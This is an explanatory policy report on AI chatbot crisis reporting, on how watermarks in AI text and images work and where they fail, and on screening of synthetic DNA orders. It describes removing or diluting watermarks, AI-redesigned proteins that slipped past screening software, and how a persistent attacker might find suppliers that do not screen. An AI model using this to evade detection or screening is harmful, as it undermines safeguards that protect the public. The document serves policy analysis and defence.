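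The comparison with a therapist is imperfect because a therapist sees far fewer people and knows them, while an OpenAI reviewer reads only text from a stranger. But if the plaintiffs are right about the two reviewers, OpenAI did notice the danger. On December 3 the judge ordered the release of most of the chat logs except, for now, conversations about weapons and explosives. That ruling dealt with secrecy and did not decide whether OpenAI should have warned anyone.

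Canada's government has proposed Bill C-34, which would also affect these decisions. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* explains that a new regulator would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP. If a user expressed an intention to hurt someone, chatbots would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human help. Companies would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*.

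Officials told Reuters that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, so little may change before the end of 2028. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would lead companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. This is a reasonable concern, since a company could be fined for missing a warning, while the harm from a needless police visit would fall on someone else.

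Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, would start with a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. The disclosures would help set a threshold only if they included how many banned users each company referred to the police, how many of them posed a real danger, and how many came back under another name.

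## Does watermarking AI outputs reduce harm?

A watermark reduces harm only if somebody later finds it and acts on it. It doesn't stop anyone from making a fake, but it stays in the output, so it can still be useful after an image or a text has left the account that made it. Banning an account, by contrast, does nothing about the fakes its owner has already made.

People use the word "watermark" loosely for several kinds of marking that work differently:

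| | What it is | What someone can learn from it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A signal hidden in the words, pixels or sound | Usually just that a certain company's AI was involved | Heavy editing, or too little content |
| Signed provenance record | A note in the file's metadata, with a cryptographic signature | Which tool made or edited the file, and who signed the record | Screenshots, uploads, changes of file format |
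| Visible label | Words or a logo that people can see | Whatever the label says | Cropping, or a platform that never adds it |

Most signed records follow an open standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company puts both a record and a watermark in its images because the record holds more detail but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Users can also ask OpenAI's tools to add a visible label, but those who want to deceive people presumably won't.

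### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token), and often several words would do equally well. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to hide a signal in these choices. Before each word, the software uses a secret rule and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the green words somewhat more likely. The lists change from word to word, so a reader sees no pattern. Someone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green words.

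Text written without the rule should contain green words only about as often as chance would predict. If *g* of *T* words are green, and γ is the share expected by chance, the test is:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top line is the number of extra green words. Dividing by the standard deviation shows how surprising that excess is.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each word (γ = 0.5) and 130 words in a 200-word passage are green. An unmarked passage of that length would have 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z = 4.2. About one unmarked passage in 90,000 would score that high. With the same 65% rate over 50 words, z is only 2.1, and about one unmarked passage in 60 would reach that score. Quadrupling the length only doubles z because the excess of green words grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation grows with its square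 root.

The signal is also weaker when a person wrote part of the text. If a person wrote half of the 200 words, the expected number of green words would be 115, and z would again be 2.1.

These odds are slightly too favourable because the z-test relies on an approximation. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the test's actual false alarm rate was consistently higher than its theoretical one. For 130 green words out of 200, the exact odds are about 1 in 75,000.

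The test also needs text in which the model could plausibly have chosen other words. *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the test has more power when the next word is less predictable, so it works less well on computer code and mathematics. A developer can strengthen the signal by increasing the model's bias towards green words, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that this may distort the text.

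### Google's SynthID-Text

In 2024, Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text, a method that can avoid this distortion. It draws several candidate words from the model's probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, a secret key and the last few words determine a random-looking score for each candidate, and the higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances.

The simplest version has two candidates and one round, with scores of 0 or 1 that are equally likely. If the candidates are different words, the winner has a score of 1 three times out of four. If they are the same word, it has a score of 1 only half the time. The winner's average score is therefore:

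1/2 + d/4

Here *d* is the chance that the two candidates differ. A detector with the key checks whether the average is above 1/2. When only one word makes sense, *d* is close to zero, so there is almost nothing to detect. Averaged over all possible keys, each word is chosen exactly as often as it would be without the watermark.

According to Nature Asia's summary of the original *Nature* paper, the method also has a distorting mode that gives up a little quality for a stronger signal. Google's researchers tested the undistorted mode on about 20 million responses from live chats with its Gemini model. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between marked and unmarked answers. The test was good evidence that marking need not make answers worse, which critics of watermarking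 still disputed in 2026, but it did not test whether marking reduced harm.

### From a hidden mark to a change in behaviour

For a watermark to protect the public from a deceptive image, a whole chain of events has to happen:

1. The generator marks the image.
2. The mark survives editing and sharing.
3. A platform checks for the mark and adds a label.
4. People notice the label.
5. They change what they believe or do.

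Companies have made the most progress on the first step. Google says that more than 180 billion pieces of content carry its SynthID marks, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July. In October, Google opened its detector for images, video and audio to everyone. The detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, and Apple will follow, according to Simons' *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (2026).

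Text watermarking came later. Anthropic now watermarks Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text. Its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists 19 models that support the watermark, although six older ones don't carry it reliably under some settings. OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI announced in October that it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks, and that business customers anywhere could switch marking on.

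The figure of 180 billion doesn't show what share of all AI content is watermarked, let alone what share of harmful content. People who mean to deceive have the most reason to use a generator that doesn't watermark its output, such as a modified open-weight model.

Outsiders also struggle to confirm that a company watermarks its text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a method in which an auditor asks a model to choose a word after a sentence the auditor controls, then checks whether the model's preferences shift with the context as a watermark would make them. This works only if the model is uncertain which word to choose, and some natural preferences look just like a watermark. Auditing would be much easier with access to the company's detector.

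### How well do marks survive?

OpenAI's own tests show that a text watermark can be fragile. With the false alarm rate set to 1%, the company's detector missed about 20% of watermarked psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 5% of those of 400 tokens. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics. When a quarter of the words were changed, the miss rate rose to 83%.

In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely, but replacing every word will.

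Watermarks in images and audio are generally more durable than those in text because there is far more material in which to hide a signal. But in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider natural, an attacker can remove any watermark from text or images without significantly reducing quality.

Watermark removal is mainly a problem with skilled and determined misusers. Many people who share a fake picture don't know it is fake, so they have no reason to remove its watermark. If the original had a watermark that survives ordinary compression and cropping, it could still help a platform label most copies.

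A missing watermark is only weak evidence that content wasn't made by AI, so OpenAI's public checking tool gives no verdict when it finds neither a watermark nor a signed record. Anyone able to forge a watermark could also add one to a genuine photograph to discredit real evidence.

### Do platforms label marked content?

The platforms are probably the weakest part of the chain. In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

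In a smaller test in October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight platforms. The file carried a C2PA record that the platforms could have used to identify its source. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where many people would not look.

Both tests happened before the EU's marking rules took effect, and the platforms may have improved since. But the Washington Post's result shows that better watermarks alone would not solve the problem, because most platforms failed to use information that was already in the file. Google's public detector lets a suspicious viewer check a file without waiting for a platform to label it. This is useful for journalists, but someone scrolling through hundreds of posts is unlikely to check any of them.

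### What do labels do to belief and sharing?

Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested labels on news headlines in two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to think it was accurate and less willing to share it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labeling the headline false. The AI label also had this effect when the headline was true and when a person had written it.

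Labeling AI outputs has mixed results for a platform that wants to reduce deception, because a label that makes people doubt a deepfake also makes them doubt an accurate article that a journalist drafted with AI. "AI-generated" describes how something was made, but readers seem to treat it as a weak warning that the content is wrong.

Labels may do even less against persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, and told some that an AI had written the text and others that a human expert had. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds or whether they intended to share the message. This makes sense because a good argument is just as good when a machine writes it, whereas a photograph's value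 as evidence depends on where it came from.

These experiments measured answers to survey questions, not what people shared on a real platform. The participants also saw the labels up close, so the effects could be smaller in a crowded feed.

As a rough illustration, suppose platforms label 30% of deceptive images, half of viewers notice the label, and a fifth of those who notice are no longer deceived (the last two figures are invented). The labels would then prevent 3% of the deception (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2). Labelling every image would raise this to 10%, and any further reduction would depend on designing labels that more people notice and understand.

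### Which harms can a watermark help with?

A watermark has almost no effect when the harm comes from using information, as in the earlier example of a user who wants to obtain a virus. The same is true of malicious code, because it runs with or without a watermark.

Watermarking is more promising against fraud, though mainly after the fraud has happened. One message from a fake dating profile may be too short to test, and the victim probably can't use the detector. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic also restricts its detector, but regulators and law enforcement are among those that can apply for access.

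An investigator can combine many messages. If a victim has kept 40 messages of 50 words each, and 65% of the words are green, the z-score is only 2.1 for one message but 13.4 for all 2,000 words together. This would be very strong evidence that a particular company's model was involved, provided that the company had watermarked the text and the scammer had not rewritten it.

The investigator would still not know who sent the messages. Anthropic says that its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation, and OpenAI's detector shows only whether it finds an OpenAI mark. The investigator would learn which company to ask, and the company could search its records if it still had them. A study for the European Commission (2026) treats logging, which means keeping a record of outputs, as a separate method of identifying AI text. Logging would make tracing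 easier, but it raises the same privacy objections as account monitoring.

A watermark that identified the user would be more useful to the police, but it would also let anyone with the key trace an anonymous dissident's leaflet. It therefore seems sensible to leave identities out of a watermark that goes into ordinary people's writing.

How much a watermark on a synthetic image helps depends on the harm. A label can correct a false belief about what a politician did, but it does much less for someone whose photo a stranger has turned into a sexual image, because viewers may already know the image is fake. A watermark can still help a platform find and remove copies, or help investigators discover which generator the abuser used, but preventing the image would be far better. The EU has taken this view. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that from December 2 the EU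 has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent.

### False accusations

A text detector can harm people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a university checks 40,000 essays that students wrote without AI. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector would flag 400 of them.

The university could require a higher z-score, such as 4.2, and would then expect fewer than one false alarm. But 4.2 is the average score for the marked 200-word passages in the earlier example, so the test would miss about half of such passages. It would detect a larger share of whole essays because they are longer. For short answers, a university would have to accept either many misses or a real risk of accusing honest students.

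A correct detection can also lead to a false accusation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a mark may appear in human writing that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. Anthropic says light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detectable. Translation is a bigger problem, because Claude chooses every word. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the translation could be strongly marked even though all the ideas are the student's.

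CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, argues that text watermarks will flag too much and miss too much, even when nobody is trying to defeat them. A watermark detected in a student's essay is therefore a reason to ask how they wrote it, but is a poor basis for punishment by itself.

### Why would a company mark its outputs?

Watermarking mostly benefits people other than the customer, so a company that does it alone may lose business. The programmer Willison (2024) cites an OpenAI survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. In the same survey, 69% expected that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations. Willison concluded that watermarking was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because a determined cheat could use another model.

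A law that applies to every company removes much of that disadvantage, but users still have an incentive to look for unmarked tools. Analysts at the research firm Gartner expect the new rules may lead more workers to use AI systems their employers haven't approved, according to Information Age. This could be worse for an employer than unmarked text, since staff might paste confidential material into a service with weaker protections.

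The two leading text watermarks differ in reach. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit marking by region. OpenAI has chosen not to make marking a global default, so people outside the EU can get unmarked text from ChatGPT through ordinary use.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act's transparency rules, in Article 50, began to apply on August 2, 2026. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, distinguishes the duties of providers, which supply AI systems, from those of deployers, which use them. Providers must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest. CEPA, a US think tank, explains that the text rule exempts material that has undergone genuine human review or editorial control.

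The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the requirement to mark AI outputs until December 2 for providers whose systems were already on the market before August 2. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the delay did not cover the other transparency duties. The grace period is now over, and a provider that fails to mark its outputs can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

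A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the law. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The European Commission has assessed the code as adequate, which gives signatories a clearer way to show that they comply.

The US has no federal requirement to watermark AI content, but California has an AI Transparency Act, which a 2025 amendment postponed from January to August 2, 2026. It applies to generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must put hidden disclosures in the content they generate, offer users the option of a visible label, and provide a free detection tool.

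California's amendment also addresses a gap in the EU's marking rules, which apply to the companies that make and use AI systems but don't require social networks to check every upload for marks. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms in California must look for standard provenance data in posts and show users what they find. Sites that host AI models for download will also have to stop knowingly offering generators that leave out the required disclosures. Neither duty will affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded, but the first covers the step at which seven of the eight platforms failed in the Washington Post's test.

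## How much dangerous DNA would order screening stop?

A company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse to make something dangerous, whereas a platform that finds a watermark is reacting to a fake that already exists. The company's customers, mainly drug companies, universities and contract laboratories, send it a sequence as text, and it ships them the physical DNA. They use it to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies, and nearly all orders are harmless.

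Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government published its first guidance in 2010. Many large suppliers now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common protocol.

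### Two checks and what follows a flag

In the first check, software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences of concern and flags close matches. *Progress Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* points out that each tool has its own algorithm and database, and that official guidance has been ambiguous. One supplier may therefore flag an order that another would ship. A single shared database would make results more consistent, but every supplier using it would share its gaps.

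In the second check, the supplier looks at who the customer is. It may review the customer's institution and publications and check whether the customer is on a sanctions list. If a sequence is flagged, the supplier usually looks more closely at the customer, because dangerous sequences also have good uses. A vaccine developer, for example, may need a gene from the virus the vaccine targets. The supplier asks who will use the DNA and why, then ships the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

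In June 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, ordered DNA containing fragments of viral genomes for work on diagnostic tests. The supplier flagged the order because part of it matched the smallpox virus, and NIST had to complete a further customer check, according to its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*.

*Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, guidance from the US health department's ASPR, recommends that suppliers and customers record every transfer of a sequence of concern. These records can help investigators trace the material later, but they can't stop an order.

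### A checkpoint that works for any AI model

A DNA supplier's checks depend only on the order and the customer, so they work even if the instructions came from an open-weight model. AI can design a dangerous organism, but somebody still has to make it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that people would have to synthesise and test an AI-generated design to learn whether it had any practical use. Price is no longer much of an obstacle. The genetic material for poliovirus cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 today, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026).

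Staff at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds DNA screening, wrote the report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. They and their research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other places to intervene, such as sales of pipettes and safety cabinets, and judged DNA the most promising. An order for DNA shows what the buyer wants to make, while an order for pipettes reveals almost nothing about the buyer's purpose. Sentinel Bio has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning seems sound.

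DNA is also only one of the things a misuser needs. IFP describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory work. Access to AI models from mid-2025 gave no substantial advantage on the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, although participants with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Screening therefore adds an obstacle to a project that already has several, and it may matter more as AI makes the others easier to overcome.

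Some routes to harm avoid order screening altogether. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reporting from an article in *Science*). Anyone who already has a live pathogen needs less from a DNA supplier, so laboratories that hold or sell pathogens need controls of their own.

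### How accurate are the screening tools?

NIST has run a monthly test of sequence screening since August 2025. Suppliers receive 1,000 sequences and label each one "flag" or "no flag". Of these, 200 should be flagged, 200 should not, and the other 600 don't count towards the score.

By July 2026 the median *sensitivity*, the share of dangerous sequences that a supplier flagged, was 0.9675. A supplier with that score missed 3.25% of dangerous sequences, or six or seven out of 200. The median accuracy, the share of all graded sequences that a supplier labelled correctly, was 0.9788. A supplier with both median scores would have made eight or nine mistakes in 400 sequences, about two of them false alarms.

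To pass, a supplier needs a sensitivity above 0.95 and an accuracy above 0.75, so it can have many more false alarms than misses. For example, a supplier that caught 195 of the dangerous sequences could wrongly flag 94 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass. Putting more weight on misses seems sensible for a safety test, but a supplier that wrongly flagged real orders at that rate would annoy a lot of customers.

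The test probably overstates how well the industry screens orders. Suppliers know they are taking it and submit their own answers, and a company that doesn't screen has little reason to take part. The test also measures only whether a supplier labels a sequence correctly, and an employee could still ship a flagged order after accepting a poor explanation from the customer.

### Can AI disguise a dangerous protein?

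Most screening tools check whether an order resembles something already known to be dangerous. This could be a weakness, because AI can redesign a protein so that it looks different but might work the same way.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a Microsoft-led study in *Science*, used computer simulations to test whether screening tools would catch about 76,000 AI-generated variants of 72 harmful proteins. The tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. After developers updated the tools, the miss rate fell to about 3%.

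The researchers never made the variants, so nobody knows how many of them would have been harmful. NIST has since worked with Microsoft and the DNA company Twist Bioscience to study the question safely, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. The redesigned proteins had predicted structures similar to the originals but often lost their function. In a later, larger study, NIST and its partners measured the activity of more than 30,000 enzyme variants from seven AI models and found that performance varied by model.

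These results make the 3% less alarming, since a redesigned protein has to get past the software and still work. The two requirements may conflict, because a protein that differs more from the original is probably harder to recognise but also less likely to work. A misuser would have to make and test designs to find out which work, and that takes time and skill.

However, the study is already dated because, according to IFP, it used design tools from around 2023. IFP expects AI progress to erode the margin of safety. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents' new abilities may leave many current screening protocols inadequate without more repairs. The 97% detection rate is best read as evidence that developers can repair screening software quickly, not as an estimate of how well the software would do against the AI models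 of December 2026.

### What happens to real orders?

After the first supplier flagged NIST's order, NIST placed the same order with other suppliers. Nine of the twelve total orders led to some follow-up before the supplier provided the DNA, and suppliers filled the other three without any follow-up.

It would be wrong to conclude that screening failed a quarter of the time. NIST gives three possible explanations for an order that passed without questions:

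- the supplier did not screen for sequences of concern
- it screened the order and judged the sequences safe
- it noticed a sequence of concern but recognised NIST as a legitimate customer

Only the first explanation clearly describes a failure. The second describes one only if the judgement was wrong. In the third, the customer check worked as it should, because a government laboratory that makes reference materials for diagnostic tests has an obvious reason to buy viral fragments. NIST does not say how many of the three orders fell under each explanation.

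The nine follow-ups also can't show whether a supplier would have refused a dangerous order, because NIST was a legitimate customer and should eventually have received its order. With only twelve orders, the true rate of follow-up could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, even if the orders were a random sample of the industry.

A more worrying result comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Edison, Toner and Esvelt tested 38 suppliers and obtained potentially hazardous genetic material from dozens of them (*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, 2026). The suppliers were not legally required to refuse, so the result shows a failing in the law as much as in the companies.

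IFP says that experts hotly debated the study's methods, but that several unpublished studies support the general finding that screening is inadequate against a determined buyer. One is by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research group. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan to vary both the customers and the sequences, which would test the whole process much better than NIST's orders did. The researchers understandably kept the results private to avoid exposing weaknesses, so outsiders have to rely on the word of people who worked on the study and campaign for mandatory screening.

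### Accuracy is not coverage

A screening tool can stop an order only if the supplier uses one. Suppose that suppliers handling 80% of orders screen them and catch 97% of the dangerous ones. If a dangerous order goes to a supplier at random, the chance that screening catches it is:

0.80 × 0.97 = 0.776

The other 22.4% get through. Suppliers that don't screen account for 20 percentage points of that, and mistakes by suppliers that do screen account for the remaining 2.4, so 20% would still get through even with perfect screening software.

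But a determined buyer won't choose a supplier at random. If they know of one that doesn't screen, they can order there, so the share of orders that go to screening suppliers is almost irrelevant. Suppose 10 large companies handle 80% of all orders and screen every one, while 190 small companies don't screen at all. Coverage would be 80% by orders but only 5% by companies, and the buyer could order from any of the 190 small ones.

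Screening coverage is hard to measure. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without saying so. IFP's lower count of about 200 companies includes only those that make gene-length DNA, and IFP says that up to five times as many make shorter pieces. Neither source gives the share of companies that actually screen.

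### Could 80% coverage deter an attacker?

IFP argues that screening can work well without reaching every supplier, because it does more than block orders. A buyer who can't tell which suppliers screen may decide not to try, and one who does try may attract police attention. IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

To support this, IFP worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande on a model of an attacker's choices. The attacker may give up before ordering, seek out a supplier that doesn't screen, choose such a supplier by chance, or get an order past a supplier that does screen. If screening catches the order, the attacker can try again unless the supplier reports them.

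A simpler version shows why these later steps matter. Let *m* be the chance that one randomly placed order gets through, and *q* the chance that a blocked order ends the attempt, because the buyer gives up or is arrested. A buyer who keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability:

m / (m + q(1 − m))

If *q* is zero, this equals 1, so a persistent buyer always succeeds in the end. The table assumes that suppliers who screen catch 97% of dangerous orders and that *q* is 50%, an invented figure.

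| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance that one order gets through | Chance that a persistent buyer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% |
| 20% | 81% | 89% |
| 50% | 52% | 68% |
| 80% | 22% | 37% |
| 90% | 13% | 23% |

Raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% hardly reduces the risk, while raising it from 80% to 90% removes more than a third of the risk that remains. IFP found the same pattern in its more detailed model, where the benefits rose quickly once coverage passed 50–60%. IFP describes 80% as a target and says there is no sudden change at exactly 80%.

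More accurate software would do much less. At 80% coverage, raising detection from 97% to 99% would cut the persistent buyer's chance only from 37% to 34%. The response to a blocked order matters far more. If suppliers seldom reported anyone and *q* were therefore 10%, the buyer's chance would rise to 74%.

By the same figures, screening would be worth most when misusers have a capable open-weight model without safeguards. In the uplift model's worked example, an AI model without safeguards led to one expected successful attack a year, and a safeguarded one to 0.25. If every attempt depended on buying synthetic DNA, and the example assumed no screening, 80% coverage would reduce these to about 0.37 and 0.09. Screening would then prevent about 0.63 attacks a year without safeguards and 0.16 with them.

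These figures assume that buyers choose suppliers at random. If 30% of them could identify a supplier that doesn't screen, the overall chance of success at 80% coverage would rise from 37% to 56%. This is why IFP also wants *strategic ambiguity*, meaning enough uncertainty about who screens that an attacker can't pick out a supplier that doesn't.

IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Fewer than 2% of cars had one, but thieves couldn't tell which, so car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it. The comparison is helpful but probably too optimistic. A car thief runs the risk with every theft, while someone planning a biological attack might need to succeed only once and could spend months researching suppliers. LoJack also worked because police went after the cars. DNA screening would need a similarly reliable response, and Monrad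 and colleagues say they are still looking to develop ways to pass warnings to law enforcement.

Keeping attackers unsure which suppliers screen also conflicts with other goals. Researchers who must buy from approved suppliers need to know who those suppliers are. A public list would tell an attacker whom to avoid, even though unlisted suppliers might also screen. IFP warns against publishing such lists for this reason, although suppliers that screen would like the publicity. National mandates are less of a problem, since an attacker has to assume that any supplier in the country might comply.

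### What screening costs honest customers

Almost every flagged order will be legitimate. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience said at the launch of the Microsoft-led study that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious proteins, according to Science News. IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. A supplier that received 100,000 orders a month and wrongly flagged 1% of them would investigate about 1,000 harmless orders and probably no dangerous ones.

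Software for checking sequences is cheap, and some of it is free. The main expense is checking customers, which companies still do largely by hand. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the AI-assisted check would add less than 2% to the price.

A bigger problem for some customers is showing that they are legitimate at all. University professors can easily pass a check based on publications and institutions, but new companies and independent researchers find it harder. IFP suggests a shared credential, so that researchers would prove their legitimacy once instead of to every supplier. Standards for checking customers are also less developed than those for checking sequences. The University of Virginia blog post *AI-Assisted Customer Screening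 for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) describes an earlier impression that the customer side of one proposed standard was "a bit undercooked".

Suppliers have little commercial reason to pay even small costs, because the benefit goes to everyone else and a competitor that skips the checks can charge less. Screening may still be worth the cost to society. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year. These figures imply costs of about £60 million a year. Screening would still pay for itself if its benefits were only a third of the estimate, which is reassuring because the chance of preventing a pandemic is so uncertain.

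### The law in December 2026

No US federal law requires every DNA supplier to screen orders. In a 2024 framework, the government instead told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened, but suppliers could vouch for their own screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that the first stage covered sequences of at least 200 *nucleotides*, the letters of DNA, and that a second stage would have lowered this to 50. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

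The replacement arrived on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, sets out what it requires. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a tool that NIST has verified
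- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will also test tools and suppliers itself, instead of letting suppliers vouch for themselves. Screening services must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report concerns they can't resolve. These changes should raise *q* in the model above. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

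The policy takes effect in stages and will not be fully in force until October 2027. NTI notes that NIST's duties depend on available funding. According to 王, Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work in so little time.

The largest gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. By one estimate, about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that serves both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has no obligation to screen. Most of the people screening is meant to stop would presumably not be buying DNA with federal grants, so the policy affects them only if it leads suppliers to screen all their customers.

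Congress could close this gap. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would strengthen screening. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier selling to US or foreign customers. Major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market, which makes sense because it would also bind their cheaper competitors.

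Europe is further from having enforceable rules. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that the EU's proposed Biotech Act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. They expect adoption in 2027. The UK has had voluntary guidance on checking both sequences and customers since October 2024. IFP says the UK government has made mandatory screening a priority.

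China has more gene-length DNA suppliers than any other country but no national screening policy. Some of its largest companies, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the IGSC and say they screen.

| | Share of gene-length DNA suppliers | Screening rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 33% | No national policy |
| US | 25% | Condition of federal research funding, taking effect in stages |
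| EU | 11% | Proposed law |

These shares come from IFP, which says 80% coverage is within reach because so few places dominate the market. But the three shares add up to only 69%. Even if all three places required screening and every supplier there complied, more than a third of the suppliers elsewhere would also have to screen to reach 80% worldwide.

A country's screening rules can influence foreign suppliers that want to sell to its buyers. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that a US requirement could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The November policy probably reaches a smaller share because it leaves out private buyers. It also does little about foreign suppliers that don't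 want American customers.

### DNA that nobody has to order

A *benchtop synthesiser* is a machine that makes DNA inside a laboratory. A laboratory that owns one can make DNA without ordering it from a supplier, so that DNA goes unscreened unless the machine screens it.

Under the new US policy, federally funded laboratories may buy only machines that refuse any job a verified screening service hasn't authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. It does not cover machines already in use. According to 王, it encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines.

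IFP says there are few benchtop DNA synthesizers for now, but it expects them to spread and to make longer sequences. Working with manufacturers now would be far easier than modifying thousands of machines later. In a separate proposal, IFP recommends security certification for the machines and says that modern cryptography makes screening possible even on a device with no internet connection. Yet Monrad and colleagues wrote in November that, as far as they could tell, no one worked full-time on securing these machines.

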